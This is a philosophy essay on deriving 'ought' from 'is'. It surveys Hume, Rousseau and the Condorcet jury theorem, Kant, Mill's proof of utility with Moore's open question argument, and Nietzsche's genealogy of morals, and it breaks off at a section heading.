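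Pigden's reading explains Hume's logical vocabulary and his target, but it doesn't explain as well his conclusion that "reason" does not perceive vice and virtue, because, as Qu observes, reason for Hume includes probable reasoning as well as proof. A third reading, which Qu attributes to the Hume scholar Rachel Cohon, fits that conclusion better. She thinks Hume meant that no one can get to an "ought" by reasoning about abstract or causal relations alone, and that facts about feelings supply what is missing. Hume makes the same point with his murder example one paragraph earlier. But Cohon counts these facts as already moral, and a report of someone's feelings need not be moral. An anthropologist can report that a village disapproves of eating pork without disapproving of it herself.

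So the paragraph is probably best read as a claim about reason, supported by a point about logic. It does not establish that facts about feelings could never count as evidence of what is good. Hume's authority also gives only limited support to Hume's law, because his own arguments, according to Elijah Millgram, depend on a theory of meaning that philosophers can no longer accept. The proofs that logicians have offered since Arthur Prior's counterexamples of 1960 have to be judged on their own merits.

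### Property, promises and two men in a boat

Later in Book 3, Hume himself moves from observations about human affairs to obligations, as he accused others of doing. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, he at least asks separately how people came to establish rules of property and why we think it virtuous to follow them.

His answer to the first question is a piece of social science. People can't supply their needs alone, but in company they quarrel over possessions, which are scarce and easy to take. They are not wholly selfish, but they care most for family and friends, and this sets households against each other. In time each person sees that it is in his interest to leave other people's goods alone, provided they do the same for him. No one has to promise anything. Hume compares two men who row a boat together by a convention, though neither has given the other his word. Pomona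 College's *Philosophy 33*, a set of course notes, ranks the outcomes for two people who want to cross a river:

| | The other man sits | The other man rows |
|---|---|---|
| **You sit** | Second best for both | Second best for you, worst for him |
| **You row** | Worst for you, second best for him | Best for both |

Neither man gains by stopping when both are rowing, or by starting alone when both are sitting, so rowing and sitting are both stable. Rowing is better because they want to get across, but an observer who saw only that the men kept doing the same thing could not tell whether it was good for them.

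Respect for property is also less secure than the rowers' cooperation, since a man who stops rowing suffers at once, while a careful thief may not. Hume admits that single acts of justice can do harm, as when a good man returns a fortune to a miser or a "seditious bigot". He claims only that the whole scheme of rules benefits everyone.

Hume's *Of the obligation of promises* tells a similar story about two farmers. Your corn is ripe today and mine will be ripe tomorrow. We would both gain if I helped you now and you helped me afterwards, but I have no reason to expect your gratitude, so we each work alone and lose our harvests. People therefore invented a form of words, "I promise", by which a speaker accepts that nobody will trust him again if he breaks his word. The requirement to keep a promise is hypothetical, because it binds only someone who needs to be trusted. Machiavelli describes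 Alexander VI as breaking every oath and still finding people who believed him.

The second question is why anyone disapproves of injustice that does them no harm. Hume answers that we feel the victims' distress through sympathy, and that we call whatever causes such uneasiness "vice", at least when we consider it in general and set aside our own interests. He thinks people first establish the rules of justice out of self-interest, then come to approve of them morally through sympathy with the public interest.

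This explains why people judge theft to be wrong. To show that it *is* wrong, Hume would need something more, and Pigden thinks he tried to supply it. For promises the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Broken promises displease informed and impartial people.
2. To be under an obligation to do something is for its omission to displease such people.
3. So we are under an obligation to keep our promises.

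The first premise is a fact and the second is meant to be a definition. If the definition is correct, Hume has derived an "ought" from an "is" without breaking any rule of logic. Pigden thinks it is incorrect, because we can conceive of informed, impartial people disapproving when someone omits an act that nobody ought to do. G. E. Moore later built an argument on doubts like this one. Hume's own wording is also more cautious than the definition. He writes that when an omission displeases us in a certain way, "we say that we lie under an obligation", which describes how people talk.

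Botwinick notes that psychological laws allow us to predict that someone will make a certain judgement but don't establish whether the judgement is correct. He suggests that sympathy closes the gap, because for Hume a judgement is correct if it comes from sympathy. That account of correctness would be a bridge premise, and a person who thinks sympathy makes us too soft on criminals would reject it.

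At the end of Book 3 Hume offers something closer to a justification. He says that the moral sense gains strength when it reflects on its origin in sympathy and finds nothing there but what is "great and good". This is a real test, because some beliefs would fail it. A man who reveres his priest's power to turn bread into flesh might stop if he became convinced, as Hume was, that priests had made it up. Someone who learns that her dislike of theft comes from concern for its victims will probably go on disliking theft. But she is then using sympathy to judge sympathy, so she could hardly disapprove of it.

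Hume's account therefore explains justice but justifies it only to people who already have the sympathy it describes. He knew that some people have very little. According to *Hume's Ethics* (2023), he acknowledged that a person with no desire to see himself as virtuous might be beyond persuasion. Hume could explain to such a person why his neighbours detest thieves, and could warn him that he might be hanged for theft.

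## Rousseau and Kant against deriving right from fact (1755–1781)

Hume explained the rules of property by describing how people behave around one another. Jean-Jacques Rousseau doubted that philosophers could tell which of our habits come from human nature and which from living under rules.

### People as society has made them

Rousseau wrote *A Dissertation On the Origin and Foundation of The Inequality of Mankind* (1755), usually called the *Discourse on Inequality*, in answer to a prize question from the Academy of Dijon about how inequality arose and whether natural law authorizes it. He separates natural inequalities in age, health, strength and intelligence from inequalities in wealth, honour and power, which depend on a kind of convention. He refuses to ask whether people with more power are better people, a question he thinks fit only for slaves to discuss in front of their masters.

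Earlier philosophers had tried to explain government by starting from a "state of nature", meaning human life before there was any government. Rousseau complains that none of them managed to describe it. They attributed greed, pride and the wish to oppress, which people acquire in society, to people who had never lived in one: "in speaking of the savage, they described the social man." Hobbes held that human beings are naturally intent on attacking and fighting, but everyone he had watched had grown up among laws, property and ranks. Machiavelli's remark that men are bad and won't keep their word is open to the same doubt, since the men he knew lived among rulers like Cesare Borgia.

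Rousseau compares people with domestic animals. Horses, bulls and even cats, he says, are stronger and braver in the wild than when raised in a stall. Someone who had seen them only in the stall might conclude that such feeble creatures need a stall. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau finds this mistake in Aristotle, who thought that some people are born for slavery. Aristotle, he says, took the effect for the cause. Slaves lose everything in their chains, "even the desire of escaping from them". If some people now seem to be slaves by nature, that is because somebody first enslaved people against nature.

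His objection applies to many arguments from observed conduct:

1. People who live under an institution behave in a certain way. Slaves, say, are docile.
2. A defender of the institution infers that it suits them.
3. But the institution would have made them docile even if it did not suit them.
4. So their docility is not evidence that it suits them.

An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely when the first is true than when the second is. If bondage makes almost anyone docile, we should expect docile slaves whether or not anybody is born for slavery. Economists now face a version of this problem with adaptive preferences, which form when people learn to want only what they can get.

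The objection removes evidence for an institution but doesn't show that the institution is bad. It is also a problem for Rousseau, who has no people untouched by society to observe either. In the preface he compares the human soul to a statue so battered by the sea that it looks less like a god than a wild beast. He says that to judge our present condition, we need accurate notions of one that no longer exists and "perhaps did not exist". He asks what experiments could reveal natural man within society, but doesn't attempt an answer.

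Rousseau proposes to begin by "laying facts aside". G. D. H. Cole, in his introduction to *The Social Contract*, takes Rousseau's indifference to historical facts to express the principle that a fact can never give rise to a right. Rousseau explains himself more modestly in the *Discourse*, saying that he is offering hypotheses, like those physicists make about how the world was formed, and not a history.

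Even if we could remove everything that society has added to people, it wouldn't follow that the original was better, any more than it follows that people should be illiterate because nobody is born able to read. Rousseau sometimes writes as if being natural were enough to make something good, and ventures that "a thinking man is a depraved animal". Yet in *The Social Contract* he praises civil society for turning "a stupid and unimaginative animal" into an intelligent being with a sense of duty. If society has made people both servile and just, we need some standard other than origin to say which change corrupted them.

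In the preface to the Discourse on Inequality, Rousseau finds two impulses older than reason, a concern for our own preservation and a dislike of seeing any creature suffer, and says that all the rules of natural right follow from them. This again moves from psychology to obligation, so Hume's question about the missing premise applies. Rousseau comes closer to stating that premise when he adds that we owe it to other people not to harm them because they can feel, and that we therefore have duties to animals too.

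### The right of the strongest

Hugo Grotius, a Dutch jurist of the early seventeenth century, denied that all human power exists for the benefit of the governed, and cited slavery as an example. Rousseau replies that Grotius's usual method is "to establish right by fact", and that no method could be more favourable to tyrants. The existence of slavery shows that some masters don't serve the people under them. But to refute the claim that power is legitimate only when it serves the governed, Grotius would have to show that slavery is legitimate, and its existence doesn't show this.

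The simplest way to establish right by fact is to say that the strongest have a right to rule. Rousseau supposes that they do, and argues that the supposition makes no sense:

1. Suppose that force creates right, so that people ought to obey whoever is strongest.
2. Then the right passes to anyone who becomes stronger still, because the effect changes with its cause.
3. So as soon as people can disobey with impunity, they may legitimately disobey.
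4. While the strong can compel them, they obey because they have to, and a duty to obey adds nothing. When the compulsion ends, the duty ends too.
5. So in the phrase "the right of the strongest", the word "right" adds nothing to "force".

In Rousseau's example, a brigand with a pistol stops me at the edge of a wood. I have to give him my purse, but if I could keep it from him, I would not be bound in conscience to hand it over, although his pistol "is also a power". Some people defended obedience by arguing that all power comes from God. Rousseau agrees that it does, but replies that sickness comes from God too, and nobody thinks this forbids us to call a doctor.

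Rousseau's argument assumes that a right can bind people who could safely ignore it. Spinoza rejected this, since he held that everything in nature has as much right as it has power. But a "right" of that kind is useless to a ruler who wants people to obey when his soldiers are somewhere else, and Rousseau thinks every ruler wants this, because nobody is strong enough to be master all the time. So he has shown that force can't create an obligation, but not that every other kind of fact fails to create one too.

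Rousseau concludes that legitimate authority rests on agreement, but he doesn't derive it from the mere fact that people agreed, because he doesn't think every agreement binds. He dismisses as void a contract "wholly at your expense and wholly to my advantage", and says that a man who sold himself could not sell his children, who are born free. He also concedes that nobody may ever have stated the terms of the social contract. Its authority therefore comes from a normative view about the terms on which free people could bind themselves, rather than from a record of what people once did.

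### Men as they are and laws as they might be

*The Social Contract* opens by seeking a legitimate form of government, "men being taken as they are and laws as they might be". On this plan, facts about people rule out some laws but don't determine which of the others to adopt. A law that works only if everyone is generous will fail, but it doesn't follow that the law should reward greed. Rousseau also hopes to unite what is right with what is in people's interest, so that they will have a motive to comply.

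Machiavelli and Spinoza had also insisted on taking people as they are. Rousseau can't mean by this that all their present habits are fixed, because he thinks laws and customs change habits. Scott argues in *The Identity of the General Will* that Rousseau's republic depends on institutions outside the law that shape what citizens want and lead them to identify with one another. If so, Rousseau's objection to Aristotle applies to his own republic. Its citizens will probably approve of it, but their approval is weak evidence that it is good, because their upbringing taught them to approve.

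Rousseau argues that a king's first interest is that his people should be too weak and wretched to resist him. Advisers tell kings that the love of their people is the best security, and that a king gains when his people prosper, but Rousseau says kings know this is untrue. He thinks Machiavelli showed clearly where a king's interest lies. Machiavelli "professed to teach kings; but it was the people he really taught", Rousseau writes, and he therefore calls *The Prince* "the book of Republicans". He thinks that Machiavelli, living under the Medici, had to hide his love of liberty, and hinted at it by choosing a hero as detestable as Cesare Borgia.

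It is doubtful that Machiavelli intended this, since he also called Borgia's cruelty merciful. But the same description of princes can help one reader keep a throne and another guard against losing their freedom, although neither can learn from it what to want.

Rousseau once treats a question of value as a question of fact, when he says that we can find out whether a people is well governed by counting them. He argues that a political association exists for the preservation and prosperity of its members, and that the surest sign of these is a growing population. So, other things being equal, the best government is the one under which the citizens multiply most, without help from immigration or colonies. He leaves the rest to "calculators", but they can judge governments by counting people only because Rousseau has already said what government is for. Population is also a poor sign of prosperity,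 since people have children even when they are poor or frightened.

### The general will

The contract creates what Rousseau calls the sovereign, the whole body of citizens making laws together. Its will, the general will, aims at the common good. He distinguishes this from the "will of all", the sum of what people want for themselves. He says the general will is what remains when we take away from private wills "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another".

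Suppose three farmers live beside a river that floods. Each wants a flood wall and would like the other two to pay for it. Added together, their wishes are three demands that can't all be met. The other two farmers oppose each wish for an exemption, so the exemptions cancel out, leaving a wall that all three pay for. A law that expresses the general will must also come from everyone and apply to everyone. Rousseau says that when the people of Athens voted honours to one man and penalties to another, they were acting as a magistrate and not as a sovereign.

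Rousseau then seems to derive an "ought" directly from an "is". Because the sovereign consists entirely of the citizens, he argues, it can have no interest contrary to theirs, and a body can't wish to hurt all its members. He concludes that the sovereign is "always what it should be", simply because of what it is. Leo Strauss later credited the general will with overcoming the gap between "is" and "ought".

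Whether the claim is true depends on what we count as the sovereign. If we count any assembly of all the citizens, it is false. A body that can't wish to hurt all its members can still hurt some of them, as when two of the farmers vote to make the third pay for the whole wall. Rousseau would answer that this vote expresses a particular will, so it isn't an act of the sovereign. This makes the claim true, but only by definition. If an assembly is the sovereign only when it wills the common good, we have to know what the common good is before we can tell whether an assembly is the sovereign.

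Rousseau noticed this fault in other people. He complains that royalist writers suppose the prince to be "always what he should be" and then easily conclude that monarchy is best. He might say that his own case is different, because a king's interests conflict with his subjects', whereas citizens who have to live under a law have no reason to make it burdensome. This is partly right, but there are exceptions. A ban on keeping goats would apply to everyone but ruin only the goatherds. And even a law that is good for every citizen may be wrong, for instance if it sends them to rob the next town.

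Scholars disagree about what the general will is. *Rousseau's Legacy in Two Conceptions of the General Will* (2012) finds two ideas in Rousseau. On one, the general will is whatever the people decide when they legislate together. On the other, it is a fact about the society that their decisions may or may not reflect. Hatch (2024), in *A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will*, thinks neither is enough. A voting procedure with no aim is no more a will than a coin toss is, and a shared will also requires a shared decision. If my partner replaces our television without telling me, we did not decide to replace it, even if she was thinking of what is good for both of us.

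Hatch therefore takes the general will to be the citizens' ability to decide together what to do, guided by a shared conception of the common good. This explains why Rousseau wants every citizen to vote on the laws, and how a law I voted against could still be partly mine. But citizens can share a mistaken conception of the common good, so a law could be entirely their own and still be bad.

### What a majority can show

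The nature of the general will matters most to people who lose a vote. Rousseau says that citizens should vote on whether a proposal conforms to the general will, not on whether they like it. If the other side wins, "this proves neither more nor less than that I was mistaken". Anyone who then refuses to obey "will be forced to be free". Rousseau therefore needs some reason to think that majorities are right about the general will.

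Grofman and Feld (1988), in *Rousseau's General Will*, look for one in a theorem published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. They read Rousseau as holding that there is a common good, that individuals sometimes misjudge it, and that a vote among people who are trying to identify it is the most reliable way to find it. Condorcet's theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the voters judge independently, then the larger the group, the more likely it is that the majority is right. For 101 voters who each have a 0.6 chance of being right, the probability that at least 51 of them are right is

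$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}(0.6)^k(0.4)^{101-k}\approx 0.98.$$

The result changes a great deal with the size of the group and the competence of its members:

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 75% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 2% |

The theorem covers the last row as well as the first. In *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989), Jeremy Waldron points out that Condorcet thought prejudice could make voters do worse than guessing, and that this was more likely in a large assembly. Rousseau wasn't confident in voters either, and calls the people a "blind multitude" that rarely knows what is good for it.

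Factions also reduce the benefit of having many voters. Suppose the 101 voters belong to three parties, none with a majority, and everyone votes as the party leader does. Any two parties can then carry a vote, so if each leader has a 0.6 chance of being right, the majority is right only about 65 percent of the time. Rousseau remarks that there are then only as many votes as associations. Waldron adds that voters can discuss the question and still judge independently. A voter can be persuaded by a neighbour's argument, as long as she doesn't simply copy the neighbour's vote.

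David Estlund thinks the worse problem with factions is that their members answer the wrong question. Rousseau says a man who sells his vote does the same, by saying what is good for some person or party instead of what is good for the state. Suppose a law would enrich 60 of the 101 citizens and ruin the other 41. If everyone asks "What do I want?" and answers correctly, the law passes by 60 votes to 41, but we learn only that the winners outnumber the losers. The 98 percent applies only when people are asking "What is right?"

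Even then, we can't learn from the votes alone whether the voters are good at answering. A result of 61 to 40 is about what we should expect if each voter has a 0.6 chance of being right and the majority is right, but it is exactly as likely if each voter has a 0.4 chance and the majority is wrong. To tell the two cases apart, we would need another way to find out what is good for the citizens. So votes are evidence of the common good only if we add the premise that people are usually right about it. Qu says much the same about Hume's attempt to learn what virtue is from what people praise.

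*Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2011) objects to using the theorem at all. It reads Rousseau as saying that the majority's opinion makes something the general will, and is not just strong evidence of it, so voters would have no independent answer to get right. Rousseau's text doesn't settle this, since he adds that counting votes works only while the majority still has "all the qualities of the general will", which suggests that a majority can fail. The majority is infallible by definition if its vote makes the answer correct, but if there is an independent answer, 101 fairly competent voters will still miss it about one time in fifty, and the person they force to be free may be right.

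### Kant

Immanuel Kant, in his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), condemns deriving the laws of what we ought to do from what people actually do, or limiting those laws by it. He was defending Plato's ideal republic against readers who dismissed it as a proverbial fantasy. Machiavelli had set aside such republics because nobody had ever seen one. Kant answers that the discouraging experience cited against the ideal might never have occurred if people had set up better institutions in time. This is very close to Rousseau's objection. If bad laws help produce bad conduct, the conduct doesn't show that better laws would fail.

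Kant also thinks that experience plays a different role in morals than in science. Finding a metal that shrinks when heated would disprove a law that all metals expand when heated. But even if everyone tells lies, it may still be true that nobody ought to. Even if nobody is obliged to do the impossible, what people have done is a poor guide to what is possible, because they may never have tried anything else.

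Kant's prohibition is broader than Hume's law, which concerns only what facts entail. Kant is talking about the source of moral laws, which he thinks is reason, so he also rules out generalizing from how decent people usually behave, and he would not accept Hume's appeal to the feelings that most people share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* (2010) describes human autonomy as the fundamental idea of his philosophy, and by autonomy Kant means that reason gives itself the moral law. Rousseau had already written that "obedience to a law which we prescribe to ourselves is liberty", but he looked for that law in the votes of an assembly of citizens, while Kant looked for it in the reason of each person. Kant therefore had to show that reason, without help from experience, requires anything in particular. The prohibition can't show this by itself, because someone could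 agree that moral laws don't come from what people do and conclude that there are no moral laws.

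## Mill's argument from what people desire, and Moore's objection (1861–1903)

Kant condemned deriving moral laws from what people actually do. Eighty years later, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that the only evidence of what is good is what people desire. He held that happiness, meaning pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing good as an end, and that we should judge conduct by whether it promotes happiness.

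### The proof in chapter 4

Mill admits that nobody can prove an ultimate end in the ordinary way. We can show that a medicine is good by showing that it restores health, but this assumes that health is good. He therefore asks whether some faculty informs us about ends, as the senses inform us about facts. His answer is desire, and the argument in chapter 4 runs roughly like this:

1. The only proof that an object is visible is that people see it.
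2. Likewise, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it.
3. Each person desires his own happiness.
4. So each person's happiness is a good to that person.
5. So the general happiness is a good to "the aggregate of all persons".
6. People desire nothing as an end except happiness.
7. So happiness is the only thing desirable as an end.

Step 6 looks false, since people also want virtue and money. Mill replies that money was originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles". People first want it for what it buys, but some come to want it for itself, even after they lose interest in buying anything. For them, Mill says, money has become part of happiness, because having it pleases them and lacking it pains them. He says the same about people who love virtue for its own sake.

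Mill treats what people desire, rather than what they do, as evidence of what is good. He points out that people go on doing things from habit after they have stopped wanting to, sometimes against their own deliberate preference. What results from habit, he says, "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good". So for Mill, a man's buying cigarettes every day would not be enough to show that smoking is good for him, and we would need to know whether he still wants to smoke.

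### Moore on "desirable"

In "Hedonism", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore objects that Mill's comparison with sight depends on a confusion about words. "Visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means worth desiring, not able to be desired, just as "detestable" means what people ought to detest. If Mill means only that people can desire happiness, he is right, but they can desire revenge too. If he means that happiness is worth desiring, the fact that people desire it doesn't prove this, because some desires are bad. Moore thinks Mill's proof needs both meanings at once.

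Moore also argues that defining "good" as "desired" doesn't save Mill's argument. Under that definition, "we ought to desire happiness because we do desire it" would mean only that we desire it because we desire it, which doesn't help anyone decide what to want. Arthur Prior thought Moore's real achievement was exposing an inconsistency in some defenders of naturalism, the view that moral truths are a kind of natural fact. They treat "pleasure is good" as a definition and then offer it as moral advice. Prior did not think Moore had disproved naturalism itself.

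Moore also attacks step 6, by distinguishing a pleasant thought from the thought of a pleasure. When he wants a glass of port, the idea of drinking it pleases him. That pleasure may help to cause his desire, but what he wants is the port. If he wanted only pleasure, he says, his desire might lead him to take wormwood instead. Mill also counts money as part of happiness, and Moore asks whether he thinks the coins are literally in the mind, among its pleasant feelings.

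### The open question argument

Moore called the mistake he found in Mill the naturalistic fallacy. In Mill's case, it consists in defining "good" in terms of a natural property, such as being desired. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore claims that "good" can't be defined at all, because it stands for something simple, with no parts for a definition to list. His main support for this is the open question argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* applies it to the proposal that "good" means "what we desire to desire", which is more plausible than "what we desire" because it allows for a smoker who wishes he didn't want to smoke:

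1. If "good" meant "what we desire to desire", nobody who understood the words could seriously ask whether what we desire to desire is good.
2. People can seriously ask this. Someone brought up to admire ruthlessness might wish he were more ruthless, and wonder whether that would be a good thing.
3. So "good" does not mean "what we desire to desire".
4. The same test defeats every other factual definition.

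Step 4 is a prediction, since Moore could test only a few definitions. The test itself is also doubtful. A child can tell circles from ovals and still wonder whether every point on a circle is the same distance from the centre. So even when a definition is correct, the question can seem open to people who use the word correctly. The underlying problem, known as the paradox of analysis, is how a definition could be both correct and informative.

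In 1939 the American philosopher William Frankena objected that Moore assumes what he has to prove. Someone can confuse two properties only if there are two. A hedonist who says that being good is the same as being pleasant thinks there is only one, so Moore can't accuse her of confusing them until he has shown that there are two. Moore could reply that the open question shows this. But she may say that the question isn't open to her, or that it seems open only because people haven't thought carefully enough about what they mean by "good".

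Later philosophers made a more damaging reply using the example of water and H2O. Whether water was H2O was once an open question too, and it turned out that water is H2O. So Moore's argument shows at most that "good" differs in meaning from any factual term. As PhilPapers describes the objection, he may have shown that moral *concepts* are indefinable without showing that moral *properties* are anything more than natural properties.

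This reply leaves open the possibility that goodness is a natural property, but it gives us no reason to think that the property is happiness. Chemists could start with samples that everyone agreed were water, then find out what water was made of and why it boiled and froze as it did. An investigator of goodness would also need agreed samples. If she starts with pleasures, she has already sided with Mill, and a monk who thinks most pleasures are temptations will reject her samples.

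### Desire as evidence

Moore's objections to defining "good" apply to Mill only if Mill was offering a definition. Sayre-McCord (2001), in *Mill's “Proof” of the Principle of Utility*, thinks he was offering evidence. On his reading, to desire something is to see it as good, much as we see a tomato as red. Orsi, in *Mill’s Proof and the Guise of the Good*, sets out an argument of this kind:

1. When we desire something, it appears good to us.
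2. The way things appear is normally evidence of how they are, though other evidence can defeat it.
3. Each of us desires our own happiness as an end.
4. So each of us has some evidence that our own happiness is good as an end.

Bad desires are no more of a problem for this argument than optical illusions are for trusting our eyes. The argument fits the wording of *Utilitarianism* less well, because Mill compares "desirable" with "visible", not "red", and we don't usually see things *as* visible. Orsi suggests that for Mill, desiring a thing is evidence that it is really desirable, just as seeing a thing is evidence that it is really there.

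The first premise also has apparent exceptions. Mill describes people who look over a precipice and feel a strong impulse to throw themselves down, although nothing about the fall appears good to them. Orsi answers that Mill calls this an impulse and never a desire. That is fair to Mill's text, but an outside observer will find it hard to tell the two apart.

The second premise is a bridge premise, and how well it supports the conclusion depends on whose evidence is meant. Sayre-McCord says the evidence is what the experience presents, rather than the fact that somebody had it. A woman who longs to play the cello already sees playing it as good. Her neighbour knows only that she longs to play, which is a fact about her. To infer that playing would be good, he must add the premise that her desires are a fair guide to what is good. Sayre-McCord thinks Mill understood that evaluative conclusions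 need evaluative premises. If so, the proof doesn't cross the is-ought gap, because it starts from how things look to people who already value something.

We may still doubt that desire is enough like sight. Rogers (2013), in *The Schadenfreude Objection to Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's Defense of Mill's Principle of Utility*, says that anyone who accepts the argument for red things but rejects it for good things must explain the difference. One explanation is that we can check colours with instruments, and we know how red surfaces cause people to see red. Desires have causes too, such as hunger and advertising, but an advertisement can make people want a product whether or not it is good.

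Mill does offer a check on desires in chapter 2, where he says that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by most people who have experienced both. Boone (2025), in *Desire as a Way of Knowing What Is Good*, says that he much prefers ice cream to opera, but he has never learned to enjoy opera, so by Mill's test he is not a competent judge. The test can correct a hasty or ignorant desire, but we can't use it to find out whether everyone's desires are mistaken in the same way, because it checks desires only against other desires.

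In *Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2000), Elijah Millgram reads Mill as believing that we can reason about what to do only by looking for means to our ends. All we can say for an ultimate end is that we desire it, so at that point "desirable" can only mean "desired". On this reading, Mill wasn't treating desire as evidence, and his argument from each person's desire for happiness to its being desirable is valid only because the conclusion repeats the premise. Millgram can point to a footnote in which Mill calls "happiness" and "desirable" synonymous terms. He adds that his reading explains why Mill wouldn't call the argument a proof in the ordinary sense, since Mill thought a real inference has to tell us something new.

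If Millgram is right, Moore was right to complain about tautology, though Millgram thinks Mill meant to remind readers of an end they already had. The evidence reading gives Mill the better argument and also fits his *System of Logic*, which, as Boone points out, sharply separates statements of what is from statements of what should be.

### From each person's good to everyone's

Step 5 is a separate problem. James Seth's *The Alleged Fallacies in Mill's Utilitarianism* (1908) quotes a critic who says the argument would work only if all human minds were rolled into one, and that as things are, "the aggregate of all persons" is nobody. Millgram compares the step to thinking that a pay rise must be good for Boeing because it is good for each of Boeing's workers. Henry Sidgwick, himself a utilitarian, noted that if everyone desires only his own share of the general happiness, nobody desires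 the whole. Mill's test would then provide no evidence that the whole is desirable.

In an 1868 letter to Henry Jones, which Sayre-McCord discusses, Mill explained that he had meant only that if A's happiness is a good and B's happiness is a good, the two together must be a good, not that each person's happiness is a good to everyone else. This reading is more reasonable, but step 4 established only that A's happiness is a good *to A*. Mill still needs a way to get from "a good to A" to "a good".

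Sayre-McCord suggests that people may desire their own happiness in the way that someone may want a cake because they see it as good. If I desire my happiness because it appears good to me, and not because it is mine, then I have the same reason to think that yours is good. It is uncertain whether people desire happiness in this way. A father who wants his daughter to win a prize may not be consoled by the thought that some other child will be just as happy to win it. An egoist can say that she feels the same about her own happiness.

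Millgram reconstructs the step differently, using Mill's test of experienced judges. If the judges include everyone who will ever live, most of them may live in the future. Mill expected education and institutions to produce people who would prefer the general happiness to their own advantage. These people would eventually make up a majority of the judges, so their verdict would apply even to an egoist alive today. Millgram thinks this argument is valid but its prediction is false, because the twentieth century's experiments in ideological indoctrination failed. Even if they had succeeded, Rousseau's point about slaves would apply, since a preference produced by training is weak evidence that its object is good. Millgram also finds the proof incoherent, because its first half assumes that nothing can be said for or against an ultimate desire, while its second half allows other people's preferences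 to correct one.

Even if everyone's happiness is good, Mill still needs the premise that equal amounts of happiness are equally good, whoever has them. Herbert Spencer objected that utilitarians assume this, and Mill replied that it is not an assumption but "the very principle itself". Mill therefore has to prove it, and people's desire for their own happiness is not evidence for it. The total happiness is also the same whether two people have five units each or one has nine and the other has one. Mill's proof doesn't show that someone who thinks the equal division is better is mistaken.

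### What is left of the proof

If desire is defeasible evidence of value, a weaker form of step 4 holds. Nearly everyone wants to be happy, and still does after experience and reflection, so each of us has some reason to think that our own happiness is good. Mill's claim that desire is the *only* evidence is harder to defend. Orsi asks us to imagine that nobody minded people destroying trees for fun, and suspects there could still be evidence that it was undesirable. Step 5 needs a premise about impartiality that evidence from desire doesn't supply.

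Steps 6 and 7 are weaker, because the same kind of evidence counts against them. If wanting happiness for its own sake is evidence that happiness is good, then wanting knowledge or virtue for its own sake is evidence that these are good too. 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) suggests that Mill may be explaining why some people only *seem* to want virtue for itself, because they have come to associate it very closely with pleasure. But Mill then needs a reason to trust people's desire for happiness while explaining away their desire for virtue. Sayre-McCord calls his own defence of the proof half-hearted, partly because he suspects that different people are committed to different ultimate values.

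Mill could still call anything that people want for itself a part of their happiness. That would save step 6, but "happiness" would no longer mean pleasure and the absence of pain, and the proof would support pursuing whatever people turned out to want. If they want power most, as Nietzsche came to think, an argument just like Mill's would imply that power is the good.

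## Nietzsche: what a natural history of morality can show (1886–1888)

Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900), a German philosopher, treated what people call good as evidence about those people, whereas Mill had treated what people desire as evidence of what is good. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Nietzsche considers the claim that we all have a categorical imperative in us, Kant's name for a moral command that holds whatever we want. He says we can always ask what we can learn from such a claim about the person who makes it. He thinks some philosophers devise a moral system to justify themselves, and others to calm themselves or take revenge. He suspects that Kant was proud of knowing how to obey and wanted everyone else to obey too.

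### Moralities as facts about people

According to Brian Leiter's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004), Nietzsche usually explains a philosopher's theories by his moral beliefs, and those beliefs by facts about his body and unconscious drives. Nietzsche also asks which sort of person a given morality is good for. One of his examples is Cornaro, an Italian writer who recommended his own meagre diet to everyone as a way to live long. According to Nietzsche, Cornaro had an extraordinarily slow metabolism and fell ill when he ate more, so the diet suited him but not most of his readers. Nietzsche thinks a morality of modesty and pity likewise suits ordinary people but holds back the few who might do something great, as Goethe and Beethoven did.

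Cornaro and his readers all wanted a long life, so they agreed on what would make a diet good for someone. But people who disagree about modesty may also disagree about whether the world needs another Beethoven.

Nietzsche applies this method at greatest length in *The Genealogy of Morals* (1887). He begins with a theory he attributes to "English psychologists". On this theory, people first praised unselfish acts because they benefited from them, then forgot this reason and kept praising them out of habit, until the acts seemed good in themselves. Nietzsche objects that this traces the origin of "good" to the wrong people. He thinks powerful people first used the word, to describe themselves.

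The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Ethics* summarizes the story he tells in the first essay. Aristocrats called themselves good, meaning noble, powerful and strong. Only as an afterthought did they call the lowly people who lacked these qualities "bad." Those people could not defeat their masters, so vengeful priests led them to take revenge by reversing the masters' values. They called the masters evil, and then called themselves good by contrast.

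| | Main judgment | Judgment by contrast |
|---|---|---|
| **Masters** | "Good": noble, powerful, strong | "Bad": lowly, common |
| **Slaves** | "Evil": the masters and their power | "Good": meek, mild, servile |

So the man the masters call good is the one the slaves call evil. Nietzsche adds that the slaves described their weakness as if they had chosen it. They called their inability to retaliate "goodness of heart" and their habit of waiting at the door "patience". He thinks the slaves' morality won and that Europe still lives by it. He connects the priests with Judaism. Although he attacked the anti-Semites of his day, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it undeniable that the book uses anti-Semitic tropes.

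Nietzsche says that a historian of morals should stick to facts he can prove, but his own story gives few dates and relies heavily on the history of words. Katsafanas reports in *Recent Work on Nietzsche's Moral Psychology and Ethics* that the philosopher Tom Stern finds no good explanation in the book of why the masters, who had the power, came to accept a morality that condemned them.

### Origin and purpose

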